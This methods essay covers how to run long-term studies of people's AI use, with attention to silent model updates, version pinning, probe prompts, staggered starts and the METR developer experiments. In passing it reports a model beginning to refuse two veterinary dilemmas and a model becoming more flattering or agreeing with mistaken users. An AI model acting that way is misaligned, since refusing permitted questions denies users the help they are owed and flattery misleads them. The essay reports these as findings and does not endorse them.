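- *Beliefs in conspiracy theories.* In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), conversations with an AI reduced belief by about 20 percent, and the reduction was still there two months later.
- *Attitudes.* In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first and by 1.9 when the researchers asked again after 5 to 10 months. With only two measurements, nobody can tell whether most of the loss came in the first week or built up over months.
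- *Intellectual humility.* *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports the same gain of 0.187 points right after the conversation and 14 days later. The interval for the change is about 0.09 either way, so up to half of the gain could have faded.
- *Telling true claims from false ones.* In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), the advantage from using a fact-checking chatbot declined within a week. It seemed to last among Americans, but only because the second test repeated some claims they had already seen. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, also found no lasting improvement in this skill.

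These comparisons mix different AI systems, questions and delays, so they can't show which kinds of effect generally last longest. Most also involve only one conversation, and an effect that fades after one conversation might persist after twenty.

Researchers also don't always know whether people stopped using AI during a break. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients lost access to a medical chatbot after their visit, yet its effect on the tests they received was still visible three to six months later. One conversation may have changed what patients asked for, or they may have kept consulting other AI tools. Groups in the same trial can also differ in how many people continue their assigned activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 22 percent of the chatbot users who answered a survey four weeks later had continued their daily task, compared with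 62 percent of the control group, who played word games.

### A break with the number of sessions held equal

Researchers could learn more by inserting a break into a series in which everyone has the same number of sessions. They would know each participant's history of use at the start, which they can't learn from account age. Participants would also finish with equal session counts, unlike the two groups of ChatGPT users, and would have many sessions rather than the single one that Corbett and Tangen studied.

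The researchers could also vary the number of sessions before the break. Suppose everyone has 20 sessions in total, and one group has 5 of them in the 15 days before a four-week break while another has 15. When the break starts, the groups have the same elapsed time but different counts. If the effect then fades by half in the 5-session group and not at all in the 15-session group, the additional sessions helped it last. A third group with 15 sessions in the 5 days before the break would show whether the sessions also need to be spread out. The study would also need a waiting group.

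People's preference for emotional support from AI is one outcome that needs such a test. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that 28 days of conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. A month without AI should reduce that shift if recent use maintains it, but the shift may last if people have got out of the habit of confiding in friends.

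Participants should know from the start when access will return, so that the researchers don't mistake sadness about losing access permanently for an effect of the break. The researchers could also assign a substitute for the AI, asking half of the people on a break to take their questions to someone they know and the other half to use a search engine. If loneliness fell only among those who asked other people, the extra contact would explain the benefit better than the absence of AI.

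## How do model updates get mistaken for effects of elapsed time?

While someone takes a four-week break from an AI system, the company may replace the model, rewrite its instructions or redesign the app. If the person enjoys the conversations less after returning, either the break or the update could be responsible. Comparisons between massed and spaced schedules have the same problem, because a schedule that covers more days leaves more time for an update.

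Suppose updates arrive at random, once every 61 days on average. The chance of at least one update in T days is then

P = 1 − e^(−T/61)

People who have 20 sessions in 4 days have about a 6 percent chance of an update during that time, and people who spread them over 28 days have about a 37 percent chance. On average, 3 percent of sessions in the 4-day arm and 20 percent in the 28-day arm would take place after an update. If an update made the AI less engaging, ratings would fall in the 28-day arm, and the researchers could easily conclude that people lose interest in AI as the weeks pass.

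The imbalance is larger when researchers compress a long period. A year of weekly conversations would span about six model updates, while the same 52 sessions held over 13 days would have a 19 percent chance of spanning at least one.

An update every two months is a realistic pace. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares what AI companies disclose about changes to their models. It found that "deepseek-chat", the name developers use to request a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, referred to ten documented releases in succession over 19 months. But real releases don't arrive entirely at random. If they came exactly 61 days apart and the study started on a random date, the 28-day arm would have a 46 percent chance of including one.

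Recruiting more people doesn't reduce this risk. If everyone starts on the same day, an update reaches the whole 28-day arm at about the same session, so its effect doesn't average out as differences between people do. The confidence interval reflects only the differences between people. A large trial can therefore produce a very precise estimate of an apparent effect of time that was actually caused by one update.

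A model update can change both what participants rate and the participants themselves. If the 4-day arm rates the old model in its last session and the 28-day arm rates the new one, their ratings could differ even if the sessions affected both groups identically. Researchers can remove that difference by having everyone rate the same version at the end. But if the new model's responses are more flattering, the 28-day arm may have come to rely on it more during the last few sessions, and that effect could still show up when everyone rates the same version.

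### Announced and silent changes

Announced releases are the easiest to handle because they have dates. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which repeated fairness tests on models that companies run on their own servers, reports that Google redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google disclosed the switch in its documentation but not in the model's responses, so a researcher who never checked the documentation could have missed it.

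Model retirements also have dates, and they can end a study early. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A study that depended on the model could have continued for another 143 days by moving to Bedrock, but a model may behave differently on another company's service. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's service doesn't have.

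Outages and lost accounts add unplanned breaks to a study's schedule without changing the model. A longer study has more days on which they can happen.

Silent changes, where the company announces nothing and the model's name stays the same, are the hardest to deal with. The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, may also stay the same. Companies can alter a model's behaviour without changing the weights by rewriting the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), adjusting a safety filter, or sending some questions to a different model.

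Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, recorded an abrupt change in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. They asked several chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics from 0 to 100. Between 27 October and 3 November 2025, Grok's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Between 8 and 11 November, they averaged 71 and hardly varied. xAI documented no new version, but on 7 November Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, which may explain the change. These early rounds were exploratory and involved fewer runs than later ones, but chance probably doesn't explain why such scattered ratings settled so closely around 71.

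Suppose researchers had begun studying on 1 November whether talking to Grok changes people's belief in this claim. People on a 4-day schedule would have finished before the change. People on a 28-day schedule would have spent most of their sessions with a chatbot that consistently called the claim credible. If they ended up believing it more, the increase would look like an effect of elapsed time.

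New interface features can change how people use an AI system even if the model stays the same. Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, watched ten students write code with and without the AI assistant Copilot. The researchers hadn't turned off automatic updates, and the Copilot extension changed during data collection, which ran from June to November 2024. In November it gained a feature that inserts code from the chat directly into a project. Only one student had access to the feature and used it for 40 percent of the time spent writing code. Each student attended a single two-hour session, so even a study without follow-up can span an update if recruitment takes months.

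People may also react to the loss of a familiar system. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 reviews of the companion app Character.AI to the app version current at the time. The average rating rose or fell by about 0.3 points on a five-star scale from one version to the next. Common phrases in the reviews included "bring back old C.AI" and "hate new update".

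This is weak evidence about the effect of any particular update. Munira and Manikonda didn't follow individual users, and they acknowledge that other events could have influenced the ratings. The app's version number also doesn't reliably identify the model, because a company can change the model without releasing a new version of the app. Still, if people dislike losing a chatbot they know, an update could lower ratings in a spaced arm even when new users would prefer the new version.

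### Keeping the model the same

The most reliable way for researchers to prevent updates is to run the model themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did. This requires a model with *open weights*, which anyone can download. Researchers then also control the system prompt, settings and surrounding software, and should keep these unchanged until the study ends.

However, researchers can't study ChatGPT or Claude this way, because they can't download the underlying models. Running a downloaded model also requires enough computing power to serve every participant, which is harder when a massed arm has several sessions a day. Renting an open model from a hosting company is easier but gives researchers less control. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers. Another,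 Replicate, labels every deployment with a code computed from its contents, so researchers can later check that the version is identical.

Researchers studying a company's own model can use *version pinning*, which means fixing the exact model and settings for the whole study. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of poor practices in software that uses language models, explains that a name such as gpt-4o is an alias, which the company can point to a newer version at any time. The name gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to one fixed version. Choosing the least random settings makes one version's answers more consistent but doesn't stop the company from switching to another.

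All nine AI companies in the comparison by Abraham and Bucknall offer versioned model names through their *APIs*, the interfaces that other software uses to send requests to a model, but only five document names that customers can pin. None of the seven companies that also have a consumer chatbot discloses which exact version the chatbot is using at a given time. Researchers therefore can't pin the model version in the app that participants use at home. To pin a version, they have to build their own chat interface around the API, and it may lack features participants are used to.

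Even a pinned model can change its behaviour. Anthropic documents the name of its model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as fixed and says that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, compared the model's answers to the same moral dilemmas in June and August:

- With extended reasoning turned off, the effect of the order of the answer options roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. This estimate is imprecise, but two larger comparisons also found falls of 41 to 48 percent.
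- The effect of asking whether the model opposed an action, instead of whether it approved, stayed at −0.273.
- On the low-effort reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59 percent of runs in June and in none in August.
- The model began refusing to answer two veterinary dilemmas.

Huang found no notice of these changes and couldn't identify the cause. Anthropic's documentation says the software around the model can change, including safety filters and the system that routes requests, but describes the resulting differences as minor. *Auditing a Moving Target* also reports results consistent with undated changes, in a newer Claude model over five weeks and in GPT-4.1 over a year. Pinning therefore protects a study from announced replacements but can't guarantee that the system participants talk to will behave the same way throughout.

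### Noticing a change

Researchers should record the exact model name, system prompt, settings, app version and time for every message. If they later learn that something changed on 7 November, they can see which conversations came before and after the change. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how AI models' personas drift in long coding sessions, includes a less detailed record of this kind. It lists each model's exact API name, the dates of data collection and, for a model with open weights, how the researchers ran it.

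A log shows only what the company reports. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that gives outsiders a way to check that the system answering a request matches the one described in its safety documents. In Huang's comparison, a log would have contained the same model name in June and August. Researchers also can't use a log alone to separate the effect of an update from the effect of later sessions. If everyone in the spaced arm started together and the update came after session 12, everyone used the new version in sessions 13 to 20. Researchers can separate the two effects only if people started on different dates and so reached the update at different sessions.

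Researchers can detect changes that the company doesn't report by sending the model a fixed set of *probe prompts* every day and checking whether the answers shift. The prompts have to test behaviour that could affect the study's outcome. Scarso and colleagues also asked the chatbots to rate a basic fact about evolution and a long-refuted theory of inheritance. Grok, like the others, rated both correctly before and after the November change, so simple factual probes would have missed the change. For a study of reliance or companionship, better probes might test whether the AI agrees with a mistaken user or encourages a lonely one to call a friend.

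Researchers also have to send the probes through the same app or API that participants use. While Grok's average rating on the web rose from 33 to 71, its average through the API stayed at 24.8. By February 2026, one Grok model averaged 75 through the API, while 13 of its 15 answers on the web were 0. Even probes sent through the right app can miss changes that depend on a participant's stored conversations, because the account that sends the probes has a different history.

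Language models give somewhat random answers, so a single changed answer proves little. When Huang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, identical questions about dilemmas 3 to 14 days apart, it gave the same answer 86 percent of the time. But its average position moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers should ask each question many times and compare averages.

Suppose the AI agrees with a mistaken user in 30 percent of probes. With 100 probes a day, the margin of error for one day is about 9 percentage points, so a rise to 35 percent would be hard to see. Combining a week of probes shrinks the margin to about 3.4 points. Frequent checking also produces false alarms. A researcher who tests 20 behaviours every day for 28 days makes 560 comparisons, and about 28 would be significant at the 5 percent level even if nothing had changed. A stricter threshold avoids most of these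 false alarms, but real changes take longer to detect.

Daily probing may also conflict with a company's terms of service. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses so broadly that the restriction might cover benchmarking. Researchers should get permission before a long study, because losing access halfway through would be worse than having no probes.

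Probes can't show how a model change affected people. If the AI starts agreeing with mistaken users 5 percentage points more often, participants may rely on it more, or they may not notice. To find out, researchers need to compare people who have the new version with people who still have the old one.

### Frozen and live models

Researchers can separate the effect of model updates from the effect of spacing between interactions by randomising both the model and the schedule. They can randomly assign people to a frozen model, which stays on one version, or a live model, which receives updates as they arrive. Both groups can use the same chat interface, with a pinned name for the frozen model and an alias for the live one.

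In this invented example, a model update on day 10 lowers ratings by 6 points. Spreading the sessions over 28 days lowers them by another 2 points, with or without the update. The table shows the final ratings.

| | 20 sessions in 4 days | 20 sessions in 28 days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Live model | 60 | 52 | −8 |

Researchers who used only the live model would attribute an 8-point drop to the longer schedule, although the update caused 6 of those points. Comparing the frozen and live models within the 28-day arm shows the update's effect directly.

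This comparison works only if an update arrives during the study. At an average of one update every 61 days, there is a 63 percent chance that none arrives in 28 days, in which case the frozen and live groups use the same version throughout. A study would have to last about 140 days for a 90 percent chance of at least one update. The comparison also tests only updates to the model behind the alias. Changes the company makes to its own chatbot's system prompt or memory won't affect people using the researchers' interface.

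People's expectations can change even when the model doesn't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards for AI have risen, using about 1.26 million votes in which people compared answers from two fixed model versions. If so, users who complain that a chatbot has got worse may be mistaking a change in themselves for a change in the model, which is the opposite of the error that updates cause. The paper acknowledges that companies can run a fixed version with different prompts or settings, so it tracks the length of each model's answers as a check. This would reveal a new limit on length but could miss a change of tone.

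People in a long study with a frozen model may come to like it less because newer systems have raised their standards. This would be a real effect of elapsed time, but it might disappear if the frozen model were the best one available. Researchers can ask participants which other systems they have tried and how the study's AI compares.

Whether to freeze the model depends on the purpose of the study. Researchers comparing the effects of 20 conversations in 4 days with those of 20 in 28 days need to give both groups the same model, or they can't attribute a difference to timing. But a study with a frozen model is a poor way to learn about the effects of using ChatGPT for a year, because hardly anyone uses the same version that long. It leaves out learning to work with new versions and missing old ones, which may be a large part of long-term use.

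A live study includes those experiences, but only for the updates that happen to arrive during it. If people become more reliant during a year with six updates, nobody can tell whether they would have done so with six different updates. A study of a frozen model is also easier to repeat while the model remains available. The frozen model is better for testing compression, and a live group can then show how much the result depends on the model staying the same.

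Researchers could also schedule an update themselves, using two pinned versions or two models they run. A random half of each arm would switch to the new version after session 10, and the other half would keep the old one. The switch would come about 2 days into the 4-day arm and 14 days into the 28-day arm. If people react more strongly in the 28-day arm, the time they had to get used to the old version matters, and a compressed study would underestimate the effect of real updates. If the reactions are equally strong, researchers could try including a year's worth of updates in a compressed study. But six updates in 13 days might annoy people in a way that six in a year would not, so researchers would have to test the faster pace too.

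## How do outside events and changing participants distort long studies?

Researchers who run the model themselves can keep it unchanged for a year, but their participants' lives will still change. A *history effect* occurs when an outside event between two measurements changes the outcome. *Maturation* is change that would have happened anyway, as people grow up, recover or settle into a new place. A first-year student who joins a chatbot study in September will probably be less lonely by December because she has made friends, which is maturation. If exams then keep her away from those friends and she becomes lonelier, that is a history effect.

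Without a comparison group, outside events and changes in participants both look like effects of the AI or of the time people have spent with it. This makes the slight fall in loneliness during the month-long ChatGPT trial hard to interpret.

### What a control group removes

Comparing users with a waiting group removes any change that affects both groups equally. Suppose going home for the holidays lowers students' loneliness by 3 points and a chatbot lowers it by another 2. Users improve by 5 points and the waiting group by 3, so the 2-point difference is the chatbot's effect. Maturation, such as students settling in, cancels out in the same way, because random assignment makes it equally likely in both groups.

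An event can fall between the finishing dates of a massed arm and a spaced arm, which makes them harder to compare. Suppose both arms begin 20 sessions on Monday 30 November, the massed arm over 5 days and the spaced arm over 20, and term ends on 11 December. The massed arm finishes a week before the end of term, while the spaced arm has its last eight sessions during the holidays. Suppose also that the holidays raise scores by 3 points and spacing has no effect. If everyone is tested after their last session, the massed arm might improve by 2 points and the spaced arm by 5, so spacing would appear to add 3 points. Testing the waiting group on both dates corrects this, because that group will show no improvement on the first date and a 3-point improvement on the second.

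The correction fails if the event affects AI users differently from other people. A news story about a chatbot giving dangerous advice may mean little to someone who has never used one, but a regular user may start to doubt a month of conversations. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, distinguish events that change the outcome from events that change how well the treatment works. In their example, a treatment to prevent heat stroke may do more good in hotter months. Subtracting the untreated group's results removes the weather's effect on heat stroke, but not its effect on how well the treatment works.

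Researchers can plan around term dates and public holidays, but not around news or government decisions. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* reports that Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers. The newsletter's author had been testing Fable as a research assistant and regained access only when the ban ended a couple of weeks later, according to its *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing*.

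Pinning the model version would not have protected a study from the shutdown. If the study had begun on 10 June, people with four sessions a day would have had about 12 of their 20 sessions before the shutdown, and people with one a day would have had 3. The same unplanned break would have come at very different points in the two arms' series.

### Starting people on different dates

Three quantities are tied together in any long study:

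start date + time in study = calendar date

When everyone starts on the same day, each extra week in the study is also one week later in the year, so no analysis can separate their effects. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people different start dates.

In this invented example, people rate an AI system once a week. Ratings begin at 70 and fall by 2 points for each week of use. An outage in calendar week 3 lowers everyone's rating by 6 points for that week only.

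| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in week 1 | 70 | 68 | 60 | 64 |
| Start in week 2 | – | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| Start in week 3 | – | – | 64 | 68 |

The date caused the sharp drop in week 3, because even people in their first week of use gave a low rating that week. With only the top row, researchers would see the drop but might conclude that people tire of the AI in their third week of use. Comparing people within one calendar week gives the effect of time in the study. In both week 3 and week 4, each extra week of use goes with a rating 2 points lower. Comparing first ratings across the rows (70, 70 and 64) gives the effect of the outage.

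This works only if people who start in week 3 would have given the same ratings as the others had they also started in week 1. Randomly assigning start dates makes the groups comparable at first, but some people may drop out or try another chatbot while they wait. If start dates differ only because people signed up at different times, the groups may differ from the outset, since the most enthusiastic people tend to sign up first. When recruitment is slow, researchers can collect volunteers in batches and randomise the start dates within each batch. *The batched stepped wedge design* develops such a design for trials in which some sites join late.

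The simple comparison also works only if an event affects new and experienced users equally. If the outage had lowered ratings by 6 points among people in their third week of use, 3 points among people in their second week and not at all among beginners, the week 3 ratings would have been 60, 65 and 70. Time in the study would then seem to lower ratings by 5 points a week instead of 2. The week 4 ratings would still differ by 2 points, so a researcher with several weeks of data could notice the inconsistency.

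Staggered starts don't separate the number of sessions from elapsed time, so researchers still have to assign the pace as well.

### Two clocks in stepped-wedge trials

Medical researchers have studied staggered starts mainly through the *stepped-wedge trial*. In this design, groups such as hospitals or offices all begin without the treatment and switch to it in a random order until everyone has it. A company could test an AI assistant this way by giving it to one office in January, another in February and so on.

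Nickless, Voysey and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed effects approach to the analysis of the stepped wedge*, define *calendar time* as the time since the study began and *exposure time* as the time since a site started the treatment. Outcomes can follow trends or regular cycles over calendar time, while the benefits of a successful treatment can build up over exposure time. Their interest came from a trial in which people with bipolar disorder monitored themselves.

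Lee and colleagues compare three descriptions of what a treatment does. Leaving out lasting differences between the offices, they are:

outcome = date effect + θ

outcome = date effect + δₛ

outcome = date effect + ξⱼ

In the first equation, the treatment has a constant effect, θ, from the day it starts. In the second, the effect depends on s, the number of periods since the office switched. In the third, the effect depends on the calendar period, j.

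Researchers have traditionally used the first equation, which can give badly wrong answers when an effect builds up slowly. Lee and colleagues describe a simulated trial with ten periods, in which the treatment effects in the nine periods after a switch are 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 6, 6 and 6. They average 2.8 and none is negative. Yet putting these effects into their formula for the constant-effect analysis gives an expected estimate of about −1.1.

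The sign changes because the analysis has to estimate the date effect partly from offices that already have the treatment. As their benefit grows, the analysis attributes the growth to a general trend, and an office that has just switched seems to be falling behind. Similarly, if attachment to a companion chatbot took months to develop, an analysis that assumed a constant effect might find that the chatbot made people less attached.

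The constant-effect analysis does much better when the effect depends on the date. In another simulated trial, the effect starts at 6 and fades to nothing over the calendar periods, averaging 1.3, and the corresponding formula gives an expected estimate of 1.0. Switching to an exposure-time analysis isn't a safe default, because it too can produce the wrong sign when the effect depends on the date. Lee and colleagues advise researchers to consider carefully beforehand whether the effect depends on exposure time or calendar time. They don't cover effects that depend on both, which may well occur in AI studies because people gain experience while news and products change.

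Researchers also lose their comparison group once the last office gets the assistant. If an AI scandal breaks after that, they can't separate its effect on everyone from its effect on the assistant's usefulness. They can avoid this by keeping one randomly chosen office without the assistant until the study ends.

If an effect changes with exposure, researchers have to specify whether they want to estimate, for example, its average over six months of use or its size in the sixth month alone. *Sample Size Calculations for Stepped Wedge Designs* warns that this choice can strongly influence a trial's chance of detecting an effect. In a staggered study, the effect in the sixth month is harder to estimate because only the offices that switched early reach their sixth month of use.

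Some studies have reported too little for readers to check any of this. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials*, a review of ten analyses published between 2010 and 2014, found that only six reported how the outcome changed over time and that one did not adjust for time.

### Spreading the massed blocks over the calendar

Fixed-count studies can use random dates more simply. Researchers can place each massed-arm participant's block of sessions at random within the period that the spaced arm takes, instead of starting the whole massed arm on day 1. If the massed arm has 20 sessions in 5 days and the spaced arm has 20 sessions in 20 days, a quarter of the massed arm would have its sessions on days 1 to 5, a quarter on days 6 to 10, and so on.

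Each day, a quarter of the massed arm then has four sessions per person, while everyone in the spaced arm has one. Both arms average one session per person per day, so a one-day outage affects 5 percent of sessions in each. If the whole massed arm had gone first, an outage on day 12 would have affected only the spaced arm.

Events with lasting effects are harder to balance. Suppose everyone takes a test seven days after their last session, and the schedules are equally effective. A scandal on day 14 lowers the score of anyone who takes the test afterwards from 60 to 56.

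| Group | Session days | Test day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massed, first quarter | 1–5 | 12 | 60 |
| Massed, second quarter | 6–10 | 17 | 56 |
| Massed, third quarter | 11–15 | 22 | 56 |
| Massed, last quarter | 16–20 | 27 | 56 |
| Spaced | 1–20 | 27 | 56 |

The massed arm averages 57, so massing has a false advantage of 1 point instead of the 4 points it would have had if the whole arm had gone first. The last quarter of the massed arm takes the test on the same day and after the same delay as the spaced arm, and scores the same. Researchers can therefore use the whole massed arm for a precise estimate and its last quarter as a check. Differences between the quarters roughly show how much the date matters.

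Even with random placement, an event can affect people differently depending on where they are in the series. The scandal on day 14 reaches the spaced arm with six sessions left, when half of the massed arm has already finished and a quarter hasn't started. People who lose trust in the AI halfway through may spend their remaining sessions checking its answers. As with model updates, adding participants doesn't solve this problem. Researchers can instead repeat the study in several separate months, since a result that appears every time is unlikely to depend on one event.

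Spreading the blocks also loses the time saved by compressing the sessions. To compare a year of weekly conversations fairly with the same 52 sessions in 13 days, researchers would have to scatter the 13-day blocks across the whole year. That is worth doing once, to find out whether the short schedule is a good substitute. A later study that used only the short schedule would be quick, but its results would still describe people in the fortnight when it ran.

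### When people won't work without AI

A long study's comparison can also become unreliable when people's willingness to take part changes. This happened to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In an experiment from February to June 2025, it found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer). It began a second experiment in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the second experiment's result.

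The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. Developers described each task in advance, were randomly assigned to do it with or without access to AI, and recorded how long it took. During 2025, many developers adopted *agentic* tools, which carry out a programming job over many steps with little supervision, and more of them declined to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they were withholding some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One withheld tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

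Random assignment can't correct for developers withholding tasks, because it applies only to the tasks they submit. If AI saves 10 percent of the time on half of all tasks and 50 percent on the other half, and all tasks would take equally long without it, the average saving is 30 percent. If developers withhold half of the tasks with the larger saving, the measured saving drops to about 23 percent. If they start withholding those tasks partway through a long study, AI will seem to become less useful over time even though only the mix of tasks has changed.

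An outside analysis supports the idea that the missing tasks matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers have the most reason to withhold those tasks, though the analysis could include only the ones they submitted.

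The second experiment's estimates are imprecise. The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The experiment also had other problems. Pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

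The returning developers' 18 percent speedup isn't directly comparable with the earlier 19 percent slowdown, because the earlier figure includes developers who didn't come back. Even if the change is real, better tools, more practice and the withheld tasks could each explain it. Developers gained practice by using the tools during the same months that the tools improved, so those two effects are hard to separate.

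The same ambiguity affects a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026). The typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. Over that year, respondents gained both newer tools and more experience. Such self-reports can also be far too optimistic. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would prevent a change in who answers from looking like a change in AI's value, but wouldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better tools.

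Becker and colleagues considered running shorter, more intensive experiments as a remedy, possibly with higher pay. More people may tolerate a few days without AI than several months, and tools and habits have less time to change. But the results of a short experiment apply to long-term use only if the pace makes no difference. They also considered giving everyone a fixed task, which stops people from choosing what to submit, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Assigning developers this way would make it even harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI.

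METR's *Notes*, a running list of its research updates, lists no repeat of the developer experiment up to mid-November 2026. At the end of that month, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot with a fixed task. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training AI models. The Fable runs reached the older model's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. METR publishes such notes with less review than its main research.

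Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so that reason for refusing or withholding tasks disappeared. But the pilot compares one AI model with another, so it can't show what either adds to working without AI. The main comparison in a fixed-count study also avoids asking anyone to give up AI, because the massed and spaced arms both use it. The study's waiting group is more vulnerable, because as more people depend on AI at work, those who will agree to go without it for months become less typical of the people the study is meant to describe.

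## Which long-term effects of AI use could be studied in less time?

A short experiment loses fewer participants than a long one, and fewer model updates and news stories occur while it runs. But its results describe long-term use only if people who have the same number of sessions over a short period end up the same as people who have them over a long one. Researchers can test this separately for each outcome.

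### The test for compression

An outcome passes the test if it changes with the number of sessions but hardly changes with their timing. Researchers have to show the first part because an outcome that AI use doesn't affect will look the same on every schedule. For the second part, they keep the number of sessions and the test delay fixed and compare at least three durations. With N sessions and an equivalence margin of δ, every pair of durations must satisfy

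|f(N, Tᵢ) − f(N, Tⱼ)| < δ

A study needs at least three durations because an outcome can rise and then fall as the sessions spread out. The formula that Cepeda and colleagues fitted to their memory experiment predicts how much people recall 35 days after reviewing a set of facts. They recall about 57 percent if they reviewed the facts one day after first studying them, 67 percent if they waited eight days, and 55 percent if they waited 105 days. A researcher who compared only the one-day and 105-day gaps would think timing hardly mattered. A third duration can catch a simple rise and fall, though it may miss a more complicated curve.

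Equivalence is harder to show among three durations than between two. With 429 people per group, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations and no true difference between schedules, a study has an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence for one pair of durations, but only about a 59 percent chance for all three pairs.

The test has to be done separately for each outcome. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes what an AI system does (such as repeatedly endorsing a user's views), how people use it (such as asking for more advice) and what happens to them (such as becoming less satisfied with human relationships). The number of sessions could determine how much advice people ask for, while their satisfaction with human relationships could change only over months.

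The result also applies only to the durations tested. Suppose 20 sessions in four weeks lower a score by 0.14 standard deviations more than 20 sessions in four days, which is within the margin. If each doubling of the period lowers the score by the same amount, spreading the sessions over a year would lower it by 0.32 standard deviations more than four days would. If each day lowers it by the same amount, the difference would be 2.1. Data from only two durations can't show which pattern is right. Some changes, such as losing touch with a friend, may not have started after four weeks. Most people also have more than 20 sessions in a year, which is outside the range tested.

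### When a known rule can correct the result

Researchers can correct the result of a compressed study if they can predict how timing affects it. Suppose each session raises a score by 0.5 points and each gain halves every 30 days. After a year of weekly sessions, the score would be 3.3 points above its starting value, because most of the early gains would have faded. After the same 52 sessions in 13 days, it would be 22.7 points above. A researcher who knew how fast the gains fade could divide the compressed study's result by 6.8 to estimate the effect of a year of weekly sessions.

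If the gains instead took 60 days to fade by half, the compressed result would be almost the same, at 24.3 points, but the result after a year would nearly double to 6.3. The correction depends on the rate of fading, so researchers would have to measure it separately, for instance by following people through a break of several months, because they can learn very little about it from the compressed study.

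A rule can also fail outside the range in which researchers tested it. In the mouse experiment, learning depended on total training time for gaps of 30 seconds to ten minutes, but not for gaps of an hour. Nobody has a comparable rule for trust in AI or attachment to it, and researchers still disagree about the details of memory after studying it for over a century. Flashcard programs, for example, use mathematical models of forgetting to schedule reviews. *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* (2026) argues that accuracy on past reviews can't distinguish between the leading models, and recommends live trials because simulations don't capture how people change their behaviour in a new setting.

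### Seven candidate effects

For the effects in this table, no experiment has compared different schedules of the same number of AI sessions, so the judgements are based on indirect evidence or conjecture.

| Effect | What would have to happen between sessions for timing to matter | Could researchers compress it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with a model's style | People forget its habits | Probably | Conjecture |
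| Declining novelty | Interest recovers | Partly, but short gaps may exaggerate the decline | Animal experiments; conjecture for AI |
| Trust learned from errors | People discover that an answer was wrong | Yes, if mistakes show immediately | Conjecture |
| Habit | Everyday situations prompt people to use AI | Only slightly | Conjecture |
| Attachment | People miss the AI or have new events to tell it about | Probably not | Conjecture |
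| Loss of unpractised skill | The skill fades through lack of practice | No | Memory experiments; conjecture for AI |
| Displacement of human contact | People see less of friends or stop contacting them | Early changes perhaps, lost friendships no | One break experiment for early changes; otherwise conjecture |

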